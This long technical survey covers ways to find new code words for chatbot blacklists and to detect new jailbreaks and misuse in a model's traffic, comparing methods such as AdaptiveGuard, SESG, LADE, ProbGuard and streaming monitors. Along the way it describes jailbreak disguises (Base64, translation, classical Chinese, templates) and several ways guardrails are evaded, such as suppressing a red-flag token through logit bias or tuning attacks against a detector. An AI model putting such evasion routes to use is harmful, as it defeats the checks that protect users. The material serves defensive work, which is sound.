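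For example, suppose "marbles" normally comes up once a day, a burst means four times a day, and p is 0.01, so each switch adds a penalty of about 4.6. Assigning a gap of x days to the burst state lowers the total penalty by ln 4 − 3x, which is positive for gaps shorter than about 11 hours. If someone uses the word three times at half-hour intervals, the two gaps lower the total by only 2.6, so the software doesn't report a burst. If the word starts coming up every six hours, each gap lowers the total by 0.64. After eight gaps, or two days, the combined reduction exceeds the switch penalty and the software reports a burst.

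Kleinberg's full model has an unlimited number of states, each faster than the last by a constant factor. The software applies a penalty for moving up that grows with the number of levels climbed, and no penalty for moving down. This produces nested bursts, such as a busy month that contains a very busy weekend. Kleinberg also applied the model to words in research-paper titles and in presidential State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2002, and ranked the bursts by weight.

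An operator who counts words once a day has daily batches rather than exact times, and the Python package *BURST DETECTION* implements Kleinberg's method for such batches. Using the share of each day's messages that contain a word keeps a general rise in traffic from looking like a burst in every word.

A burst only means that a word has become more common, and the reason is often harmless. "Fentanyl" will burst after a celebrity's overdose, and "ice" will burst in a cold week. On social media, a few bots posting the same advertisement or thousands of people reposting a single message can produce a burst. A code word that spreads slowly over a year may never produce one. The method is most useful for deciding which candidates reviewers should look at first.

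### Neighbors of words already on the list

Counting ignores how words relate to each other. An operator who has already listed "heroin" and "cocaine" can instead look for words that people use in similar ways. Word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, gives each word an embedding based on the words that usually appear around it. An embedding is a list of numbers, like those DIESEL uses for whole texts. To expand a blacklist, the software calculates each word's average cosine similarity to the listed words and proposes the words with the highest averages.

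But words used in similar contexts aren't always similarly harmful. Methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, appears in many of the same sentences as heroin, so it would probably be one of the first words the software proposed. If nobody reviewed the proposed words, the blacklist could stop a chatbot from naming the treatment as well as the drug.

Word2vec also gives each word a single embedding, whatever its meaning in a particular sentence. "Ice" can mean methamphetamine, but most people who write it mean frozen water, so those uses dominate its embedding and pull it away from "methamphetamine". The method can therefore find slang with only one meaning, such as "ammo", but tends to miss code words like "ice".

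Zhu and colleagues measured this on 1.27 million Reddit posts about drugs and online drug markets, written between 2008 and 2017. They started from plain drug names and checked the candidates against the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug slang. Only one of word2vec's top ten candidates was on that list, and nine of its top hundred.

First selecting the words more typical of the drug posts than of Wikipedia raised the number of correct candidates to three in the top ten and 18 in the top hundred. Combining over-representation with similarity evidently works better than using similarity alone, but 82 of the top hundred candidates were still wrong by this measure.

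CantReader, a system from 2018, also uses embeddings, but to find words that appear in different contexts in criminal forums than in ordinary text. This should pick out "ice", because drug dealers' posts about it don't mention freezing. None of its top ten candidates from the drug posts was on the list. Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce the much better results its developers had published, even after contacting them, and found the system very sensitive to its settings.

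### Filling in the blank

Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem of multiple meanings by starting from sentences instead of words. Their method hides a known term in a sentence and uses a language model to predict what else could go there. They call it self-supervised because the training examples come from the text itself, without anyone labeling sentences.

The software needs a collection of posts and a list of plain terms, such as drug names. It finds every sentence that contains one of the terms and replaces the term with a blank. It then gives the sentences to BERT, a small Google language model from 2018 that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. BERT has already been trained further on the same posts.

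Some sentences are too general to be useful. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about heroin, jobs or gold. The software therefore keeps a sentence only if one of the known terms is among BERT's five most likely words for the blank. It then adds up the probability of each word in BERT's vocabulary across the remaining sentences and ranks the words by their totals.

Suppose two sentences are clearly about drugs, and a third, more general one is about something hard to find. In the drug sentences, BERT gives "weed" probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, and "jobs" 0.001 in each. In the general sentence, it gives "weed" 0.01 and "jobs" 0.35. When the probabilities are added across all three sentences, "jobs" has the higher total, 0.352 to 0.31. Without the general sentence, "weed" has the higher total, 0.30 to 0.002.

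The tests also covered weapons, using a mixed collection of 310,898 posts, and sexuality, using 2.9 million posts from the social network Gab. The reference lists of correct answers for these two subjects came from slang dictionaries. The table shows the share of each method's top 10 and top 100 candidates that were on the reference lists.

| Method | Drugs, 10 / 100 | Weapons, 10 / 100 | Sexuality, 10 / 100 |
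|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 10% / 9% | 30% / 18% | 10% / 9% |
| Word2vec after comparison with Wikipedia | 30% / 18% | 30% / 18% | 40% / 13% |
| Fill in the blank, all sentences | 30% / 26% | 30% / 15% | 50% / 15% |
| Fill in the blank, filtered sentences | 50% / 36% | 40% / 20% | 70% / 19% |

The filtered version was best throughout, but a reviewer would still have to reject most of a hundred candidates. The true precision is probably somewhat higher, because the reference lists were incomplete. Zhu and colleagues checked ten of the highest-ranked drug candidates that had been counted as wrong, and judged that only five were. Some of the others, such as "md", were drug terms missing from the official list. The wrong ones were related words like "pressed", which describes how manufacturers make pills.

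Zhu and colleagues did not measure what share of the code words in these posts the method missed, because some words on the reference lists never appeared in the posts and others appeared only in their ordinary sense.

The method can only propose single words from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, so it can't find phrases, new coinages or unusual misspellings. A coinage that nobody uses in ordinary text stands out immediately in word counts, so an operator would do well to run both methods.

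In an early trial on hate speech, the fill-in-the-blank method produced many false matches. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because people use slurs loosely and interchangeably with ordinary swear words, whereas "pot" in the drug sense always means marijuana. They also point out that the people in their data may not have been hiding anything, since "pot" is what most people on a drug forum call marijuana. The tests therefore don't show how the method would perform against people trying to evade it. Those people would have to change the surrounding sentence as well as the word, which could make the message harder for its readers to understand.

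A reviewer also needs to know what a candidate means. Zhu and colleagues trained a second system that hides the candidate in sentences where it appears and predicts which of the plain terms belongs there. It first discards sentences that don't seem to be about the subject, then takes a vote among the rest. With 33 drug names to choose from, the top answer was right for 20% of the code words, compared with 3% for random guessing, and the right answer was among the top three for 38%. For weapons, with nine choices, the top answer was right 33% of the time. These answers are useful as hints for a reviewer but too unreliable to go straight into a rule.

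### Asking a language model for variants

Larger language models can read a message and point out the disguised words directly. *IPKE-MoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way for Chinese, where writers can disguise a word by replacing a character with an asterisk, using only the initials of its pronunciation, or splitting a character into its parts. For example, one disguised form of the word for drug trafficking writes the two halves of its first character separately. Writers can also substitute a similar-sounding word, such as "address book" for "homosexuality".

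The method runs in a loop:

1. The software asks a language model to list the sensitive words in each message and the type of disguise, without giving it any examples.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar answers, sets aside the outliers and picks a typical answer from each group.
3. The model writes a definition of each type of disguise based on these typical answers.
4. The software asks about the messages again, this time including the definitions and, in later rounds, some of the typical answers as examples.
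5. It keeps the answers that recur often enough across rounds, and repeats the process for five rounds in all.

The loop improves its own instructions without anyone writing new examples. But it also learns its own mistakes, because an error the model makes consistently will survive. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that the gains leveled off around the fifth round and warned that further rounds may accumulate errors.

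The researchers tested the method on 2,766 Chinese texts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of extracted words that are correct, with recall, the share of correct words that the model extracts. A partly correct extraction could count as a match. The researchers further trained Baichuan, an open model with 14 billion parameters, for this task. They used ChatGLM-4-Plus, a commercial model, unchanged.

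| Type of disguise | Baichuan, one prompt without examples | Baichuan, full loop | ChatGLM, full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 67.1 | 71.4 | 39.7 |
| Similar sound | 56.3 | 65.9 | 30.7 |
| Altered characters | 66.8 | 71.4 | 39.6 |
| Abbreviation | 69.4 | 73.3 | 40.7 |
| Changed meaning | 75.5 | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| Borrowed term | 54.2 | 58.2 | 27.2 |

The loop added 4 to 10 points to Baichuan's scores. The gap between the two models is more than 30 points for every type, which suggests that training on the task matters much more than the loop, although the models also differ in other ways. This is a problem for an operator looking for new words, because training requires labeled examples, which only cover disguises that are already known. Most of the test data also came from existing collections of euphemisms and hate speech, so the scores may not carry over to newly coined words.

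Wang, Gao and colleagues report that, with ChatGLM, the loop costs $1.36 per 100 messages and a single prompt costs $0.33. At those prices, a million messages would cost $13,600 with the loop and $3,300 with a single prompt. It would make sense to run the loop only on messages that a cheaper method had already selected.

The method missed a comment that called for the release of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, and described him as a world hero. The comment was racist but contained no disguised words. A reader has to know who Chauvin is to understand it.

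A text can also contain a sensitive word without being harmful, as in the paper's example of a student who swears twice in delight at passing an exam. Wang, Gao and colleagues therefore pass the extracted words to a separate classifier, which classifies the whole text. It reached an F1 of 0.838, compared with 0.803 for a simpler classifier built on the same Chinese language model. They used the test set to decide when to stop training, so these scores are probably a little high.

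The choice of sensitive words also matters. The examples include disguised words for homosexuality as well as disguised insults, so a model trained on them will find any new way of writing "gay" as readily as a new slur. The operator has to tell the two apart before blacklisting a word.

### Describing the ways people hide a word

New code words appear all the time, but the tricks behind them change more slowly. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts these tricks into 11 classes with 33 subclasses, based on how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it. One class covers altered spellings such as "coc@!ne", and another covers ciphers such as 161 for AFA (Anti-Fascist Action), where each digit gives a letter's place in the alphabet. Others cover emoji, nicknames, metaphors and switches between languages. For example, a left-pointing arrow before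 "deew" means the word should be read backward, as "weed".

To test whether these descriptions help, the researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts from October 2025 to May 2026. Two people marked every coded expression and agreed closely. Three language models then looked for coded expressions, with and without the 11 descriptions in their instructions. The table gives the results first without the descriptions, then with them.

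| Model | Posts classified correctly | Coded expressions found | Proposed expressions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% → 84.3% | 48.3% → 62.3% | 79.1% → 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% → 83.2% | 61.8% → 66.0% | 74.6% → 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% → 82.8% | 53.4% → 58.9% | 68.3% → 71.3% |

The older techniques did much worse. Using word2vec to measure similarity to known code words classified 51.5% of posts correctly, below the 55.2% that would have come from labeling every post ordinary.

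The descriptions mainly made GPT-5.4 propose more expressions. The posts contained 1,737 coded expressions, so the figures imply that it found about 240 more of them and made about 230 more false proposals. Sonnet, which did best without descriptions, gained the least from them.

An incomplete set of descriptions can be worse than none. Firoozfar and colleagues also tried four earlier classifications of coded language, and two of them lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy. Instructions about misspellings, for instance, probably make a model more likely to miss other kinds of coded language. GPT-5.4 recognized 59% of the posts that contained a cipher without any descriptions, between 32% and 56% with the earlier classifications, and 95% with the new descriptions. That comparison somewhat favors the new classification, because the researchers used its definitions to decide which posts counted as ciphers.

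The descriptions also improved accuracy on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews that a different team had collected and labeled. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 70.0% and Sonnet's from 71.9% to 80.7%, though GPT-5.4 still found only 36% of the expressions. About 15% of the expressions in the English posts combined two or more tricks, which suggests that many new code words will be new combinations of old tricks. Someone would still have to update the descriptions to cover a completely new trick.

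In ordinary traffic, a much larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong. The researchers chose some of the posts by searching for likely code words, and 44.8% of the final set contained coded language. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4 with the descriptions caught about 77% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If only 1% of 100,000 posts were coded, it would flag about 770 posts correctly and about 9,900 wrongly. Firoozfar and colleagues say such a detector is suitable for initial screening but not for automatic enforcement. They add that a coded expression may be harmless, since vulnerable people also use code to discuss sensitive subjects safely.

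### Why a code word is usually a poor hard ban

A good code word is hard to ban because it looks innocent. Zhu and colleagues point out that "pot" can mean marijuana or a container, and "heater" can mean a gun or a household appliance. The table lists some coded forms and the kind of blacklist entry that might suit each.

| Coded form | Hidden meaning | Ordinary use | Suitable entry |
|---|---|---|---|
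| coc@!ne | Cocaine | None | Hard ban |
| deew | Weed | None | Hard ban |
| pot | Marijuana | Cooking, gardening | Context rule |
| heater | Gun | Heating a room | Context rule |
| Keep Yourself Safe | "Kill yourself", which has the same initials | Sincere advice | Context rule |
| 161 | Anti-Fascist Action | Any sum or address | None |

The forms that suit a hard ban are the ones a chatbot is least likely to write unprompted, so banning them has little effect, good or bad.

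Even very strong evidence from word counts doesn't justify banning an ordinary word. "Marbles" was about 40 times as common in flagged text as in ordinary text. If flagged conversations make up 0.1% of a service's traffic, a billion words would include about 400 uses of "marbles" in flagged text and about 10,000 in ordinary text. About 96% of the uses blocked by a hard ban would be ordinary. A word would have to be about 1,000 times as common in flagged text for even half of its uses to occur there.

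A longer entry can sometimes reach that figure. The same counting method works on pairs of words, and "pressed marbles" should be much rarer in ordinary text than "marbles". But the operator needs a large sample of ordinary text to confirm that a phrase is rare enough. If a phrase appears 15 times in the 100,000 flagged words and never in a million ordinary ones, its true rate in ordinary text could still be as high as three per million. At that rate, 95% of its uses would be in ordinary text. Ruling this out would take tens of millions of ordinary words.

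A hard ban on "marbles" would also leave the instructions for pressing them intact, just as a ban on "fentanyl" would.

A detected code word is more useful as a clue about the request. Zhu and colleagues built a sentence filter to identify such words' meanings. It hides the candidate word and classifies whether the rest of the sentence is about drugs, and it was right 90% of the time on test sentences. That test was fairly easy, because it compared sentences about drugs with random ones. It should be harder to tell whether "pot" means a container or cannabis when both kinds of sentence are about growing plants. If a request contains a code word and such a filter flags the sentence, an operator could have the model refuse, or pass the whole conversation to a detector.

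## Detecting new kinds of misuse in a model's traffic

Counting words is a poor way to find two kinds of new misuse. The first is a new harm requested in ordinary language. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that noticed its safety filter had let through requests for help with gambling. The second is a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese or a role-play.

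Other detectors look at the whole request, the whole reply or the model's own probabilities. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) lists five approaches to detecting jailbreaks: rules for known patterns, trained classifiers, searches for unusual inputs, checks on replies, and methods that read signals inside the model. Many of these run as guardrails, which are separate, usually small models that screen a larger model's input or output.

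### Flagging unfamiliar requests

A guardrail can fail badly on a disguise that was missing from its training data. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% of them in plain English, 50% inside a misleading template, 20% inside computer code and 12% in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. These results are for only one guardrail, which missed more than a quarter of the requests even without a disguise.

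AdaptiveGuard treats such disguises as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the guardrail learned from. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, learns to label 19,138 short prompts as safe or unsafe.
2. During the same training, 17,176 known jailbreak prompts teach it to separate ordinary prompts from unusual ones.
3. The model turns each new prompt into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far that list is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one.
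4. If even the shorter distance is above a threshold, the software flags the prompt as out-of-distribution. The best threshold in the tests was one that 99% of the training prompts fell below.
5. Each flagged prompt triggers a small update to the model.

The distance in the third step is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here f(x) is the prompt's list of numbers, μ is the average for safe or unsafe prompts, and Σ records how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. A difference of 5 from the average counts as 5 for a number that usually varies by 1, but only 0.5 for a number that usually varies by 10.

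The test set contained 1,050 jailbreaks, made with ten techniques, and 954 ordinary prompts. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. The 96% "accuracy" in the paper's summary is the F1 score, which combines these two figures. The same two figures imply that AdaptiveGuard wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At these rates, if one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, about 97% of the flags would be wrong.

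The test also had no prompts that were unfamiliar but harmless. One of the ten techniques translates the request into Zulu, so the detector would probably flag a Zulu speaker's question about a toll bill. It might also flag a long email pasted in by a customer, because the training prompts were all under 100 characters. The researchers chose that limit to match typical questions at Transurban, the toll-road company that took part in the study.

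### Learning without forgetting

Yang and colleagues tested the updates by giving the model one detected jailbreak at a time and measuring how many of 50 others made with the same technique it then caught. The model reached its best result after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). Simple templates took two updates, and encoded and translated requests took more. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four.

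Training on new examples can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AdaptiveGuard limits this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is a table of original weights, and B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the correction has only 49,152 learned numbers, so it is less able to disturb the model's earlier behavior.

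The model's median F1 score on familiar prompts varied by at most 0.4 points during the updates and ended at 85%. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the score was 80%. Both methods caught a median of 100% of the new jailbreaks.

In a more realistic test, one copy of the model learned all ten techniques in sequence and caught at least 98% of the jailbreaks on average. But the researchers tested it on each technique right after training it on that one, so the result doesn't show whether it could still catch the first technique after learning the tenth.

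An update takes 0.6 seconds, far less time than a reviewer needs to approve a blacklist entry. This speed is useful only if the examples are correctly identified as harmful, and in these tests every example was a real jailbreak. On live traffic, a system that treated every unfamiliar request as harmful would train itself to block harmless ones, and people could cause this deliberately by sending many odd but innocent requests. Ming and colleagues also point out that harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

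### Grouping conversations

A group of similar unfamiliar requests is much stronger evidence of a new kind of misuse than a single one. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in 2024, used a language model to summarize conversations without their private details, grouped the summaries by meaning and named each group. Staff could notice an emerging use without reading individual conversations.

SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), the system that Ming and colleagues describe, applies a similar idea to keeping a guardrail current. It has been running at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, since April 2026. The software turns each conversation into an embedding, finds the ten most similar examples in the guardrail's training data, and computes a novelty score:

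s(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest examples

A conversation with a similarity of 0.9 to all ten training examples it is compared with gets a novelty score of 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.4. The software also scores the training examples against one another and keeps any conversation that scores higher than 99% of them. It groups these conversations by similarity and sends a group to the security staff once it contains at least 30. The staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. After an update, the new examples join the training data, so similar conversations no longer count as novel.

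The minimum of 30 keeps one-off oddities from reaching staff, but it could also hide rare, serious misuse. Sangfor still learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers. Its staff collect new jailbreaks by hand from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, recent papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of them unreliable.

How much a group of conversations can add to a blacklist depends on what is new about them. Word counts from the gambling conversations might turn up names of betting sites, which would be reasonable entries. In a group of classical Chinese jailbreaks, the most over-represented words would probably be archaic particles, and banning those would stop the model from quoting classical literature. The existing list may still be useful here, because if the model answers a disguised request in plain modern language, an output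 ban still blocks the listed words.

### Turning a few examples into many

Thirty examples are enough to recognize a new problem but usually too few to train a reliable classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate more examples. They showed it a successful jailbreak, asked it to summarize the technique, and had it write variations aimed at other harmful goals. They generated 1,000 variations for each of six techniques.

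The best of their five defenses trained a guardrail on these variations. With one real example of each technique, it reduced the success rate of further attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using modified versions of the techniques by a factor of more than 15. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 12% when the guardrail was trained on repeated copies of the original examples and 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of variations.

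Another defense comes closest to supplying entries for a blacklist. A language model wrote regular expressions to match the jailbreaks, then revised them to avoid matching harmless prompts. After one example of each technique, these patterns cut the jailbreaks' success rate more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on modified versions of the jailbreaks. The patterns filtered requests, but patterns for output would probably have the same weakness, since small changes defeat exact matching there too.

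Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognize a harmful reply after the model has sent it. They warn that responding quickly may not be enough if a single reply can cause serious harm.

SESG goes further by generating harmless examples as well as harmful ones, about 4,000 in total per threat. For a new jailbreak technique, a language model works out the rewriting rules and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests, so the guardrail learns that a style such as classical Chinese isn't dangerous in itself. For a new subject, the harmless examples stay on that subject, so SESG might pair a request for gambling tips with one for advice on quitting.

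This addresses the main gap in AdaptiveGuard's tests. The same pairs could also improve a blacklist, although Ming and colleagues don't use them that way. If a word count showed that "poker" was equally common in the harmful and harmless halves, the operator could leave it off the list, because it wouldn't help tell the two kinds of request apart.

SESG adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over. One of the threats tested was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, so the method can evidently also speed up political censorship.

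*GuardrailAgent* (2026) removes people from the process. It searches for new public collections of jailbreaks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and chooses among them by signs of popularity. That seems risky, because someone could publish misleading examples and inflate their popularity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws on experience with deployed classifiers, recommends regular attacks by human testers because a system tuned only on synthetic tests can overfit to them. It also found that ordinary infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks. In a blacklist system, one such bug would be a logits processor that silently stops running.

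### Reading the first token's probabilities

Safety training changes the probabilities of the first words in a model's reply, so those probabilities carry information about the request. MULI, a 2024 method, uses a simple classifier trained on the logits for the reply's first token. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the output probabilities of the first few tokens.

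Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, developed a more detailed version called LADE. They first ran harmful and harmless requests through a model and calculated a gap for every token v in the vocabulary:

Δ(v) = |average probability after harmful requests − average probability after harmless ones|

LADE uses the 500 tokens with the largest gaps. For a new request, it takes the probabilities of those tokens, rescales them to add up to 1, and measures the average distance to the five most similar requests in a set of known harmful ones. If the distance is below a threshold, LADE refuses before the model has written anything.

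Obvious refusal words, such as "Sorry", are not enough to detect harmful requests reliably. A detector that used only refusal words wrongly flagged 39% of harmless requests to Mistral and 46% of those to Qwen2. On Llama 3, accuracy rose from 45% with one token to 89% with ten and 97% with 500. The signals come largely from safety training, since accuracy was 68% on a Gemma model without safety training and 94% on the version with it.

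LADE takes 34 milliseconds per request and needs no second model in memory, while WildGuard, a dedicated classifier, takes 553 milliseconds. LADE's false positive rate varies a lot from model to model. The table shows the share of harmless requests it flagged. The first column covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Near-harmful | Security | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
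| Llama 3 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.0% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 10.1% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

With LADE on Mistral, one medical question in eight would get a refusal. LADE can also miss attacks almost completely. Gemma complied with 42 of 50 prompts from one automated jailbreak method without LADE and 41 with it.

Lee and colleagues updated LADE without retraining by adding jailbreaks that had evaded it to a second reference set. LADE then caught 93.5% of other jailbreaks made by the same method, up from 42%, but it also wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. Updating the detector is therefore almost as simple as adding a blacklist entry, and it similarly increases false positives. When the researchers tuned an attack against the updated version, LADE caught only 48% of the resulting jailbreaks.

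The 500 tokens would make a poor blacklist because they indicate how the model is about to respond. A high probability of "Sorry" often means that safety training is working, and banning that token would make refusals harder to write without making the request any safer. An operator who uses both methods should run the detector on the probabilities before the blacklist or a customer's own logit bias changes them.

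### Estimating where a reply is heading

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a reply will turn out harmful from its first few tokens. An ideal word ban would require h, the chance that a reply finishes without a violation. ProbGuard estimates 1 − h, but counts a reply as a violation if a judging model rates it unsafe, whatever words it contains.

To create the training data, the researchers took the beginning of a reply and had the language model finish it 16 times. If the judge rated four of the endings unsafe, the target was 4/16, or 25%. ProbGuard then learned to predict this figure from the request and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each position. In use, it makes the prediction without generating any endings.

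The researchers tested ProbGuard against six jailbreak methods on Qwen3-8B, checking after ten tokens. The average success rate was 46% with no defense, 2.4% with Llama Guard 3 and 0.75% with ProbGuard. No method succeeded against ProbGuard on more than 1% of prompts, or one in a set of 100.

A guardrail that stopped every reply would score 0% on this test, so the result means little without a false-alarm rate. ProbGuard's main results don't include one for ordinary requests. Its training prompts were also all harmful, so its behavior on everyday traffic is hard to predict.

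The probabilities seem to contribute less to ProbGuard's accuracy than the training targets do. On one set of prompts, ProbGuard's mean squared error was 0.0141. A version given only the tokens the model had chosen scored 0.0159, while the best competing system scored 0.115. Most competitors were built to give a yes-or-no answer, so a test of exact percentages also puts them at a disadvantage.

### Following the reply as it is written

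Ordinary classifiers are built to judge finished replies and do badly on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained the Streaming Content Monitor to judge a reply token by token as it appears. They trained it on about 29,000 requests and replies with a label for every word.

Labeling the words was difficult. The researchers tried comparing the probabilities from the uncensored and safety-trained versions of a model, and asking a capable language model to pick out the harmful words, but judged neither method good enough. Instead, they had a language model label whole sentences, and software marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. Anyone trying to extract blacklist entries automatically from harmful replies may have the same difficulty.

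The monitor stops a reply once it has counted k harmful tokens. Raising k within the range tested increases the share of stopped replies that are harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduces the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer support, where interrupting a harmless answer is a bigger problem.

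The versions of the monitor with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters all had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies) above 0.95. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier scored 0.79 when judging unfinished replies. On average, the monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens. Harmful replies in the dataset average about 416 words, so a user watching the text appear would typically see about 75 words before the reply stopped.

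The monitor can respond to context that no list could capture. In one example, a reply begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and offers a guide for people determined to do it. The monitor reacts to this shift, although the word "However" would be useless as a blacklist entry.

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write a previously unused token from its vocabulary when its reply is harmful or about to become so. The training also keeps harmless replies, and the text after the flag, close to what the original model would have written. The provider's software can detect the flag and remove it before the user sees the reply.

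The operator can make the flag more sensitive by adding a positive number to its logit, which is almost the reverse of a blacklist. Adding 5 raises a probability of 0.1% to about 13%. In the tests, the researchers left the logit unchanged and measured the probability directly, treating anything above 0.1% as an alarm for two of the models and above 1% for the third. Measuring the probability is more reliable than waiting for the software to draw such an unlikely token.

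The method stopped nearly all attacks that forced a reply to start with agreement or requested up to 16 replies in the hope that one would be harmful. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed. The method was weaker against attackers who could alter the model's internal activations, but such an attacker has the model and could ignore the flag anyway. A provider that offers a logit-bias setting would have to exclude the flag token from it, or a customer could set the token's bias to −100 to suppress it.

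### Feeding, switching on or replacing the list

An operator can use a detector to find new entries for the blacklist, to turn the blacklist on during a suspicious conversation, or to replace it by refusing requests or stopping replies directly.

| | Feed the list | Switch the list on | Replace the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow if people review the entries | Immediate for each conversation, but new entries still need review | From seconds for a new reference example to a day for retraining |
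| Cost | The detector can run later, on a sample of traffic | The detector runs on every conversation | The detector runs on every conversation |
| Explainability | People can read every entry | People can read the entries, but the reason they applied is a score | Mostly a score |
| False positives | A bad entry affects every user | Limited to conversations that the detector flags | The user loses the whole reply |

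To see how the errors combine, suppose a list changes 50% of harmful replies and 5% of ordinary replies on the same subject. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the list's. These rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Harmful replies affected | Ordinary replies affected |
|---|---|---|
| List always on | 50% | 5% |
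| Detector switches the list on | 45% | 0.1% |
| Detector refuses | 90% | 2% |

Switching removes nearly all the damage to ordinary replies and loses little of the list's effect. The 0.1% figure is probably too optimistic, because the words on the list may also set off the detector.

Refusing makes more sense when the detector is confident, because a blacklist still lets the model explain the procedure in other words. Switching the blacklist on suits conversations where the detector is only moderately confident and refusing would annoy too many harmless users. It also suits words that do harm by appearing at all, such as slurs. LADE produces its result before the first token, so the blacklist can cover the whole reply, but a detector that needs ten tokens leaves those ten uncovered unless the software holds them back.

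Cutoffs are easier to choose when the detector gives accurate probabilities. Suppose the operator considers one harmful reply as bad as 20 unnecessary refusals. If p is the probability that a reply is harmful, refusing is better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 4.8%. If the detector's score only ranks replies from safer to riskier, the operator can't do this calculation until someone has checked how often replies with a given score are harmful.

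Using a detector to find new terms for the blacklist takes fewer resources than its other uses and is easier to audit, but it works only when the misuse has distinctive words. If a jailbreak is new in form, the detector itself has to catch it, or the operator has to retrain the detector.

The blacklist is still needed for strings that must never appear, such as a customer's account number. The Streaming Content Monitor catches most harmful replies, but it stops them only after they have begun, and the account number may be in the first line.
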